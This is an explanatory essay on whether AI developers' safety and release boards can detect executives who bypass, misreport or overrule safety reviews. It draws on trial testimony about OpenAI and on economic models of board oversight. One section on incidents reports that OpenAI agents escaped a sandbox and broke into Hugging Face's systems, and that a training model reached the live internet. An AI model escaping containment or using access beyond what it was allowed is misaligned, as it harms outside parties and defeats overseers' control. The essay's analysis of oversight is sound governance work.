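# Whether internal safety and release boards can oversee executive overrides at AI developers

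## What safety and release boards do, and what counts as an executive override

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and some have boards or committees that read the results and judge whether the release should go ahead. These boards depend on executives to bring them the models and respect their judgments. In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in court that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, according to The Verge's trial report, *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026). When asked whether she believed Altman had told her the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré wrote in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some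 Very Interesting* (2026).

Murati gave this testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A jury rejected the suit later that month, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and her account is one witness's sworn testimony, not a finding of fact. OpenAI had a safety board, and people inside the company understood that new models went to it. According to Murati, a question from one senior employee to another exposed the untrue statement.

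An executive override is a decision by a chief executive or other senior officer that sets aside, avoids or misstates a required safety review. The review's place in the company's structure has a large effect on how much damage an override can do and who is likely to notice it.

### Three levels of review

A release board is made up mostly of staff, who review a model or feature shortly before release. The board in Murati's testimony was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. In an October 2023 statement quoted in Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft said the two companies had defined capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a review before a model's first release. Part of the review was to find out what the model could do.

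Management assigns employees to a release board and can dissolve it. It has somewhat less control over a joint board, because OpenAI's chief executive cannot reassign Microsoft's employees, though presumably either company could stop taking part. A release board can have real power to decide, but only as long as management allows it. Accounts of the DSB refer to its approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, for instance, mentions a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India that Microsoft ran without that approval.

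An advisory group sends its findings to executives, who make the decision. At OpenAI, this group is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a team of internal safety leaders from across the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with making biological weapons, sets out the group's working rules. The SAG reads a Capabilities Report, which contains a model's test results. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership", which the policy defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

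The same leadership appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The policy does not specify who may dissolve the group. Leadership could presumably let the terms run out. It could presumably also amend the policy, since the SAG only makes recommendations on amendments too. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a staff body still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. That team was separate from the SAG and assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

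Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also leaves the final decision on deployment to executive officers or their delegates, who receive a recommendation from staff. The same officers judge whether staff prepared the recommendation in good faith.

A committee of the board of directors is outside the chief executive's chain of command. The board is legally responsible for the company or nonprofit, and it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. It also appoints the committee's members and can dissolve the committee. A chief executive cannot do either alone, but will still have influence if they sit on the board or have the directors' loyalty.

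OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to this level and has been both an adviser and a decision-maker. The directors formed it in 2024 to advise them, as Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. Altman was then a member. Within months he had left and the committee had gained the power to delay a release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. OpenAI (2025) later described that power in the same terms.

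### Advising and deciding

A body has the power to decide on a release if the release stops when the body disagrees or never answers. If the release can go ahead anyway, the body only advises. Its name is a poor guide to which role it has.

By that test the SAG is an adviser by design, since the framework allows leadership to act without the group and states that the group cannot "filibuster". Its one small decision-making power is to make the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. According to Murati, Altman said the lawyers had already answered a similar question.

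Among bodies that do decide, it matters whether the power is one of approval or one of delay. A release board with the power of approval works like a locked gate, because nothing should go out until the board has said yes. A committee with the power to delay works more like a brake. The release goes ahead unless the committee acts, and the committee cannot act on a release it has not heard of. So an executive who wants to get past a gate has to claim an approval, or claim that no approval was needed, and other people can check such a claim. An executive who wants to get past a brake may only have to keep quiet. (The SSC also oversees safety evaluations for major releases, as Engadget noted, which ought to tell it what is coming.)

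### Four kinds of override

| Kind | What the executive does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Never puts the model or feature before the body that should review it | A chief executive switches on a new model for customers in one country and does not send it to the release board. |
| Misreporting | Tells people that a review was passed, or was not needed, when that is untrue | A chief executive tells directors that the release board approved a voice feature which it has yet to discuss. |
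| Overruling | Lets the review take place, then openly decides against its advice | An advisory group asks for another month of testing, and the chief executive writes down why he disagrees and releases the model. |
| Rule change | Alters what needs review, or the standard for passing it, so that the decision complies | A week before launch, a chief executive raises the test score that counts as dangerous, and the model now falls below it. |

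Executives can combine these. In Murati's account, misreporting would have opened the way to a bypass.

An override is defined by what is required, so releasing a model without review is not an override if no rule requires review, though it may be reckless. Companies tend to write rules that leave some leeway. OpenAI's framework applies to a deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that earlier safeguards do not address. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. An executive who calls a release a minor update is therefore making a claim about whether review applies, and someone must be able to question that claim. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model needs a safety review to advance from each stage of development to the next, but that the company's determinations "may be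 reviewed" with the SAG. If "may" means that consulting the SAG is optional, an executive could leave it out of such a decision without breaking a rule.

### Why an executive may overrule but not misreport

Some overruling is legitimate. OpenAI's framework makes leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks", so a chief executive who listens to the SAG and releases the model against its advice has followed the rules. There is a reasonable case for such rules, because advisers who answer only for risk can always ask for one more test, and a single decision-maker is easier to hold to account than a group. The case against them is that this person often has the most to gain from the release. Both arguments concern how a company should write its rules, and neither makes an open decision by the authorised person misconduct. If the rules instead give a committee the power to delay, an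 executive who releases over its objection has broken them, even if the executive does so openly.

Misreporting cannot be defended in this way. An executive with the authority to overrule has no need to misreport, and one without that authority is misreporting to take a decision that belongs to somebody else. Even if the model turns out to be harmless, misreporting leads colleagues not to insist on a review they would otherwise have demanded, and it keeps directors from knowing that there is a decision they could reverse.

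An executive can misreport a lawyer's advice in good faith. Murati's answer concerned what she understood, so it does not establish what Altman believed at the time. An honest mistake deserves less blame than a lie, but the review is just as necessary because the people who relied on the statement are misinformed either way.

Rule changes are the hardest to judge from outside. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity (roughly, the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help), until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model got that far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework, after determining that an upcoming system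 called Astra may have reached a critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said to expect an update, but this one came when a looser standard would have been most convenient, so the rewrite alone doesn't show whether OpenAI was following its plan or relaxing its rules for convenience.

It would help to know whether the reviewers backed the change and whether directors saw it before it took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, says that material changes to the framework go to the SSC "for oversight" and promises to publish them, with reasons, within 30 days of the update. Microsoft also allows itself 30 days, so either company could release a model under a new rule before anyone outside has read it.

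A company can also write rules that allow it to loosen its safeguards later. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. An executive who lowered safeguards under these conditions would still be following the framework.

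### Overrides and incidents

An override is a choice by someone senior, unlike an incident that executives did not know about. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. Both cases concerned what the models did and how fast people noticed, and Business Today describes no executive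 decision behind either.

Better monitoring of this kind does little about overrides, because it tracks how models behave rather than what executives decide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the ways the company may learn of a safety incident: automated monitoring, escalation by employees, feedback from users, notice from regulators or the press, and review of activity on and off its platforms. Of these, a worried employee, a regulator or a reporter seems most likely to raise something a chief executive did. The line between an incident and an override can blur afterwards if an executive learns that a model escaped and then misreports it, telling reviewers that its tests went smoothly.

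### What must hold for oversight to work

For directors to check an override, five things have to be true. The decision must leave a record. Someone outside the executive's control must see it. That person must be able to reach the board of directors. The board must be able to establish the facts. And it must be able to act on them. One failure is enough to break the chain. If each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. (The real conditions are surely not independent, since an executive who controls the records probably controls some of the people too.)

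Overruling leaves the best record, because a review took place and somebody wrote down its advice. In its framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG and the group's reasoning. A bypass produces no report, so the only trace is a released model with no matching review. To find it, someone has to keep lists of both releases and reviews and compare them.

The person making the comparison should not owe their job to the executive they are checking. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation, so more people could notice a discrepancy, but they work for that executive. A partner company's staff on a joint board are more independent, as are internal auditors, who test whether a company's controls work and report to the directors rather than management.

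Findings are of little use without a reporting line, a route for passing them upward. OpenAI's original plan of December 2023, as quoted by ETV Bharat, called for the SAG to send its reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". Executives cannot filter a report that directors receive at the same time. Microsoft offers employees an anonymous channel and protection from retaliation, but its framework does not specify whether their reports reach directors.

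Directors do not observe the company's daily work, so a director who hears that something is wrong has to ask about it. OpenAI's framework allows the SSC to require reports and information "from OpenAI Leadership". In the case of an override, that means asking the person under suspicion or people who report to that person. Murati could settle her doubt by asking the general counsel directly, but a director would first need to know there was a reason for doubt and then get an equally candid answer.

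On paper, OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course. If a model has already been released, the company can withdraw it from its own servers but cannot recall copies that users have downloaded. Directors can also dismiss a chief executive, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, alleging that he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days after staff and Microsoft, a key investor, pushed back, as Harrison Dupré recounted.

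## Why a board's power depends on what it is told

OpenAI's directors can reverse a decision to release a model, but only if they know about the decision. Economists have long studied this problem in ordinary companies, where the board has the final say but the managers know far more about the business. Their models explain how a board with full formal power can end up approving whatever reaches it, and why making the board stricter can leave it less informed.

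### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over directors, directors over top executives, and top executives over division heads. At each level, the subordinates may make the decision in practice.

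In their model, a superior and a subordinate, such as a board of directors and its management, choose among several projects or choose to do nothing. At first the projects all look alike. Each party then puts effort into investigating, and either learns exactly what every project is worth or learns nothing. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate suggests. If only the subordinate learns it, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. She keeps the right to overrule him and might have preferred another project, but she has no reason to overrule him because some of the projects are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than following his advice.

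Suppose a board's own inquiries succeed 20% of the time and the executive knows which project they want 90% of the time. The executive's choice then goes through on their word alone in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), even though the board still has the right to decide. These percentages, like the figures in all the worked examples below, are invented to show how the arguments work and are not estimates for any company.

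The result depends on the two people's aims being reasonably close. The superior approves a proposal she cannot assess because she expects, on average, to gain from the project the subordinate prefers. But Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the possible projects would do real harm, and the superior can verify the subordinate's evidence, she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. A release board with the power of approval can likewise refuse every model that arrives without test results. This does not prevent a bypass, because the board can refuse only what somebody submits.

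Superiors are more likely to approve proposals without checking them when they are overloaded or the decision is urgent. Someone who supervises many people has less time to look into each proposal. If a product will soon be obsolete, every week of checking uses up part of its useful life, so the superior stops checking sooner, and may not check at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. Both pressures presumably apply at companies that release models often and compete to be first. An executive can add to the urgency by submitting a model late. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate with an unwelcome project might delay it for this reason, and that a wary superior would then examine late proposals more closely.

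They also consider an arrangement in which the subordinate needs no approval but the superior can stop the project afterwards, though stopping it does some harm too. She then steps in only when letting the project continue would do more harm. A committee that can delay releases is in much the same position. Halting a launch that the company has already announced is more damaging than refusing it in private, so the committee will probably let through some releases that it would have refused if the company had needed its approval first.

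Splitting oversight between several bodies, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with their joint Deployment Safety Board, can strengthen or weaken it. If the overseers all want the same thing, each may leave the checking to the others. If their interests differ, each has more reason to investigate for itself. A veto also becomes more likely, but the subordinate may be able to play the overseers off against each other.

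### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

The subordinate can also affect what the superior finds out. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, he has information that would make her investigation easier and decides whether to share it. He gains from a well-informed superior only if the project she prefers is likely to suit him too, so when their aims are too far apart, he does better to withhold it.

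Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, find a similar conflict at the top of a company. Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, who must give them information for them to do either job well. An earlier working paper, Adams and Ferreira (2005), sets out the model. The chief executive learns which set of projects matters to the company and decides whether to tell the directors. Directors have little time, so without this information they may not know which projects to study. They then decide how hard to monitor. If their monitoring succeeds, they impose the project they prefer; otherwise the chief executive chooses, with whatever advice the directors can offer.

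An informed board monitors harder because it has more to gain from taking over the decision. An independent board also monitors harder, since its members' careers depend less on the chief executive. The chief executive, meanwhile, values being in control, partly because subordinates and future employers may lose respect for someone whose board overrules them. Sharing information brings better advice, and it means that a board which does interfere at least knows what it is doing. But it also makes interference more likely. The chief executive shares the information only if:

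gain from better advice ≥ extra chance of interference × net loss from interference

Suppose the better advice is worth 3 to the chief executive, and interference by an informed board would leave them a net 10 worse off. They will share information as long as doing so raises the chance of interference by no more than 30 percentage points. That increase is proportional to the board's independence, so the chief executive stops sharing once the board is independent enough. They would tell everything to a fairly friendly board, for which sharing adds 20 points, but nothing to a stricter one, for which it adds 40.

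Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board than with a fully independent one. But if the chief executive values control very highly, a board friendly enough to be told the truth would hardly monitor at all, and shareholders may prefer a strict board that has to find things out for itself.

A safety board has less to offer an executive in exchange for information than the directors in this model do. An executive in a hurry may put little value on its advice, and one who puts no value on it will withhold information if sharing it would even slightly raise the chance of interference. Adams and Ferreira examine a board that monitors without advising, as they say German supervisory boards do. A chief executive who values control enough tells such a board nothing, so it can monitor properly only when it learns the facts independently. If that happens 30% of the time, the company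 gets on average 30% of the monitoring that a fully informed board would provide.

Making such a body more independent does not reduce the information it receives, because the chief executive was not going to volunteer any. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became more independent when Altman left it. If the model is roughly right, how much that helped depends on what the committee can learn without relying on executives. Adams and Ferreira similarly conclude that, for company boards in general, more independence does not improve governance unless directors also get better access to information.

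These claims are hard to test against real boards. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, in a survey of research on boards, warn that who sits on a board and what the board does are determined together. For example, a company might appoint stricter directors because it is in trouble, and a simple comparison would then make strict directors look harmful. Adams and Ferreira also concede that measuring how much managers tell their boards would be difficult.

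### When silence gives the secret away

An older argument suggests that withholding information should not work at all. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a seller who has data about a product's quality and can withhold some of it but cannot falsify it. He credits another economist, Sanford Grossman, with essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper.

The same argument applies to a release board. Imagine that every model gets a danger score from 1 (safe) to 4 (dangerous), that each score is equally likely, and that the executive wants the board to think the model is safe. If executives never showed their scores, the board would assume the average, 2.5, so an executive whose model scored 1 would reveal it. Silence would then mean a 2, 3 or 4, which average 3, so an executive with a 2 would reveal it too. That leaves 3 and 4, which average 3.5, so an executive with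 a 3 also has a reason to reveal it. Only an executive with a 4 has no reason to reveal the score, so the board can treat silence as an admission of a 4. Milgrom describes the listener's attitude as "extreme skepticism", and a seller who faces it can do no better than disclose everything that matters.

This works only if the evidence is truthful and the listener can tell when someone is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that his version of the second assumption is extreme, since his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Misreporting breaks the first assumption. In Murati's account of the model that was to skip review, the problem was an untrue statement, so being suspicious of silence would not have helped her, but asking the general counsel did.

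Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. By the same reasoning, a board that has time for only five of forty test results, and lets an executive choose them, should assume that the other thirty-five are no better than the worst of the five, but few boards are likely to be that blunt with a chief executive.

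In practice, managers do withhold information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why they withhold even facts such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors may not know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like a manager with none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple example in which a seller's information about quality is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good findings and says nothing about bad ones. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has bad findings or inconclusive ones, so they overrate a poor product.

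Suppose now that, in the danger-score example, half the time nobody has tested the model, and the executive cannot prove that it is untested. Out of eight equally likely cases, four have no score, and the other four have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Executives still reveal a 1 or a 2, but those with a 3 or a 4 now stay silent. The board therefore hears nothing in six of the eight cases. Its best guess for each of the four untested models is 2.5, and the other two score 3 and 4, so the average is about 2.8. An executive with a 3 has no reason to reveal it, and the board judges even the most dangerous model to be only slightly worse than average.

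A second source of information can undo some of this. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn bad news on their own. If the manager then reveals evidence that things are not as bad as investors feared, investors can infer that the manager had been withholding it. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, show that, contrary to common intuition, more public information can lead managers to voluntarily disclose more. If boards work the same way, an outside source may also make the executive more forthcoming.

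### A release board without a list of launches

A release board that does not know what the company plans to launch is in the same position as Dye's investors. If no model arrives for review in a given month, the board can't tell whether none was ready or an executive sent one to customers without review. Usually none was ready, so the board can't treat every month without a submission as a sign of misconduct, and an executive who bypasses review can go undetected.

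A board with a complete list of planned launches can draw a conclusion when it is told nothing about one of them. If a model is due out on the 12th and the board has received nothing about it by the 10th, someone has to explain why. This puts the board closer to the position of Milgrom's buyer, who knows when a seller is withholding information. But an executive who draws up the list can leave a model off it, so the board also needs a way to check the list against what customers are using.

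A board can also hear about overrides through a reporting channel, such as an employee hotline. If no reports come in, how much that should reassure the board depends on how often the channel would report an override when one had happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any quarter that an executive has overridden a review, and that the channel never produces a false report. Out of 1,000 such quarters, 100 would have an override and 900 would not.

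If 100 of 1,000 quarters contain an override and the channel reports half of them, the board receives no report in 950 quarters, 50 of which contain an override. The chance that a quarter without a report contains an override is therefore 5.3%, compared with 10% for all quarters. If the channel reports 90% of overrides, only 10 of the 910 quarters without a report contain one, and the chance falls to 1.1%. If the channel reports none, the chance stays at 10%.

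A board may be wrong about which kind of channel it has, and it cannot tell from silence alone. If directors hear of no overrides and think their channel reports 90% of them, they will put the risk at 1.1%. If the chief executive's staff are actually blocking every report, the risk is 10%.

### How likely detection must be

A channel can also prevent overrides if executives expect it to expose them. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with standard models of monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion or embezzlement. More checking always improves behaviour in the standard models, but in theirs it also discourages the subordinate from looking for good projects. Bypass and misreporting fit the standard models fairly well, because the rules already forbid them. Open overruling by an authorised executive does not fit, and punishing it would mainly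 teach executives to be less open.

Suppose an executive gains 2 from an override but loses 10 if directors discover and punish it. If the board can always punish an override it discovers, the executive's expected gain is 2 minus 10 times the chance of detection. The override stops being worthwhile when that chance is above 20%.

The board might instead have three independent channels, such as a partner company's staff, internal auditors and an employee hotline, each with a 10% chance of exposing the override. The chance that all three miss it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of detection is 27.1%, which is enough to deter the executive. Two channels would give 19%, which is just short of enough. But if reports from all three pass through the executive's own office, which either forwards them all or stops them all, the three channels work as one and the chance of detection is still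 only 10%.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Chance the board can impose the penalty | Executive's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent channels | 27.1% | 100% | −0.71 |
| Three channels through the executive's office | 10% | 100% | +1.00 |
| Three independent channels, weak penalty | 27.1% | 50% | +0.65 |
| Five independent channels, weak penalty | 41.0% | 50% | −0.05 |

If the board's penalty lasts only half the time, the chance of detection has to exceed 40% to deter the executive. Three independent channels are then no longer enough, and the board would need five. If the penalty lasts less than one time in five, even certain detection would not deter an override in this example. Altman returned quickly after he was dismissed in 2023, so a chief executive could reasonably doubt that a board's penalty will last.

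The gain from an override matters just as much. If launching before a rival raises that gain from 2 to 4, the threshold doubles to 40%, even if the penalty is always imposed. Real channels are also rarely independent, because the auditors, the partner's staff and the hotline may all rely on the same few engineers to notice a problem. Three such channels would probably detect less than 27.1% of overrides, though more than 10% if each sometimes catches overrides the others miss.

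### What the models leave out

People in these models weigh gains against losses, and loyalty plays little part in their decisions. Adams and Ferreira include directors who are close to the chief executive, but assume only that these directors find monitoring more burdensome or lean towards the chief executive's preferred projects. Employees may cover for a leader they admire even when reporting would be safe. Others will report despite serious harm to themselves because they think the public is in danger. Loyalty could therefore make a reporting channel much worse or much better than its formal design suggests.

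Aghion and Tirole briefly describe how a superior who deals with many subordinates can gain a reputation for intervening only when it matters, which might encourage them to be more open with her. The deterrence example leaves out the loss of colleagues' trust, which may hurt an executive more than any penalty the board can impose. It also leaves out the admiration some executives earn for releasing products quickly.

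Aghion and Tirole's model also leaves out honest disagreement about risk, which is a more serious omission, at least for AI. In their model, anyone whose investigation succeeds learns exactly what each project is worth, but test results don't reveal that about an AI model. An executive and a safety board can want the same outcome, read the same report and still disagree about whether to release. An executive who considers a worrying result meaningless may leave it out of a summary without meaning to hide it from the board. The threat of punishment is unlikely to do much to prevent this.

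The examples also ignore false alarms. Suppose the channel that catches half of all overrides also raises an alarm in 5% of the quarters when nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 quarters, 100 of them with an override, it would produce 50 true reports and 45 false ones. Directors would have to investigate all 95, perhaps delaying safe releases, and after enough false alarms they might stop taking the reports seriously. Adding channels increases both kinds of report. Three independent channels of this quality would expose about 88 of the 100 overrides, but they would also raise false alarms in about 128 of the other 900 quarters.

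## What testimony and reporting show about OpenAI in 2022 and 2023

Four times in 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's directors or one of its senior officers learned that a safety review had not gone as they had understood, or that a product had reached the public without their knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit and journalists' interviews with people involved.

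Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2018, testified that she had believed its structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. She and other directors came to have "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them.

### Microsoft's test in India

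In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India using GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The test went ahead without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), bypassing the body that existed to review such models before their first release. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan described the test in a letter to Altman, citing press reports.

Microsoft ran the test, and the complaint about Altman is that he did not tell OpenAI's directors about it. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on how the directors found out. As McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it.

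At least one employee therefore knew about the missing approval before the directors did. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored". The directors heard about the test only after it had begun, and might have found out much later if the employee had not spoken to McCauley.

Microsoft, the partner company on the joint board, went ahead with its test in India without approval. A partner's staff are supposed to make such a board more independent, but Microsoft's members of the DSB would have had to object to their own employer's test, assuming they knew about it.

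Microsoft at first denied that the test had taken place. It reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists pursued the story, according to Warren and Trahan. The denial may have been an honest mistake by spokespeople who asked the wrong colleagues. If so, they had no reliable way to look up which models Microsoft had tested and whether the DSB had approved them, and OpenAI's directors probably had none either.

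TechCrunch reported from the trial that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, thought the India model itself posed no great risk. If she is right, the missed review did little direct harm. But the DSB's review was partly meant to find out what a model could do, so the people who skipped it could not have used its findings to know that the risk was small. thezvi argues that the test still had lasting effects because it put the idea of "Sydney", the name of Bing's chatbot persona, into later training data. That is a commentator's judgment about a side effect that a safety board probably would not have predicted.

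### The three GPT-4 enhancements

Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents, which showed that the DSB had approved only one. Keach Hagey reported this in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025.

Toner could check the claim through ordinary, official channels because the DSB had the power of approval and kept records. The documents she asked for showed whether the DSB had given its approval. But a director who trusted Altman would have had little reason to ask. If the DSB had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they would not have had to depend on Toner being suspicious enough to ask.

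Altman may have mistaken a review in progress for a finished one, or repeated what somebody else had told him. Even if his errors were innocent, the directors faced much the same practical problem, because an executive who is wrong about two out of three approvals is a poor source on the next one.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, was also a director at the time. His sworn deposition of October 2025 provides a small check on Hagey's reporting. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read him two passages from the article. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a time when the board might be willing to replace Altman. The article also said he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but he testified that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had not spoken to Hagey and did not know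 who had. Neither passage concerned the enhancements, so his answers give only a rough idea of how far to trust the article's account of them.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She added that she was used to the board not being told about things.

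Shivon Zilis, who was also a director then, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis has an interest in the case because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but her account fits Toner's on this point.

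The ChatGPT launch is harder to call an override. The two directors complained that nobody had told the board, not that ChatGPT had skipped a required review. OpenAI presented the chatbot as a research preview, and executives may have thought it too minor to bring to the directors, but the board had no opportunity to disagree.

The directors apparently found out about the launch at about the same time as the public. That was a short delay, but it was too late to ask for more testing before the launch. A list of planned launches would have helped them more than a quick report afterwards.

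### The exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

Murati's testimony about the exemption that lawyers supposedly granted is first-hand and under oath. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026), published in The Verge, reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, found "misalignment" between his account and Altman's, and, to be safe, made sure the model went through the DSB. Lawyers in the case identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

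By this account, the untrue statement did not lead to the model bypassing the DSB. Murati knew that new models normally went to the DSB, could question the person whose advice Altman had cited, and had the authority to send the model for review. She also asked early enough for the review to take place. A director might have had the authority, but would have had none of the other advantages.

Murati testified that Kwon and Altman were not saying the same thing, which could mean that Kwon gave a qualified answer and Altman took it as a yes. According to a reporter's post that Harrison Dupré reproduced, a lawyer asked Murati whether she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest by the autumn of 2023, and she paused for a long time before answering "not always". That is a weaker charge than saying he routinely misled her.

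McCauley also testified about the exemption, but at least one account of her testimony is confused. According to a press report that Sarkari Forms reposted, she testified that Altman had wrongly said the model needed no safety review "before its launch in India". This seems to merge the Turbo episode with Microsoft's test of the original GPT-4. Either McCauley or the reporter could have made the mistake.

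| Episode | Review in question | How it came to light | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | DSB approval before the test | An employee mentioned it to McCauley after a board meeting | After the test had begun |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements | DSB approval of each one | Toner asked for the documents | After Altman had told directors that all three were approved |
| ChatGPT launch | No missed DSB review alleged; directors complained that they had no notice | Directors saw it on social media | Once the public could use it |
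| GPT-4 Turbo exemption | DSB review of the model | Murati asked Kwon; Sutskever later told directors | Before the review, in Murati's case; before Altman's dismissal, in the directors' |

In these accounts, the directors never learned the news from a regular report. Toner and Murati found out because they asked questions, and the other two discoveries came from an employee's remark and from social media. There may have been more episodes, since an override that nobody noticed or mentioned would not appear in testimony or the press.

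### How officers reached the directors

Because Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both sat on the board, Sutskever took his concerns to the three directors he regarded as independent: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether Sutskever had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and sent it to the three directors by a form of disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

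Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The Verge (2026) reported that, by some accounts, she more or less started the internal conversation about Altman, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. The memo also had a section on what it called subtle retaliation against Murati for giving Altman feedback. Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague it described as present at their meetings, so the section is not independent evidence of retaliation, but it may help explain why officers preferred to approach directors in private.

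One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the DSB. Under questioning from Eddy, Sutskever said he had never talked to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed that. He had thought he knew at the time, but he was relying on what Murati told him, and it had not occurred to him to check with the other people the memo named.

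Sutskever still thought second-hand knowledge could be useful as "an invitation for further investigation". The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed these suggestions and had not discussed doing so with the other directors.

This matters because the directors may have thought they had more evidence than they did. Suppose, with invented figures, that each officer had a 20% chance of being wrong about a particular event. If Murati and Sutskever had both seen it for themselves, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that both were wrong would be 4%. If Sutskever was only passing on what Murati had told him, the chance would still be 20%. (Toner and McCauley also had experiences of their own to draw on, including the enhancements and the employee's remark about India.)

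Checking would have been risky because Kwon was a senior officer of the company Altman ran, and asking him about the DSB might have alerted Altman to the discussions. The directors would have struggled to both keep the inquiry secret and test the evidence thoroughly. The disappearing email made this worse because it was a poor way to preserve a record the directors might later need to defend, though copies survived with lawyers and possibly elsewhere.

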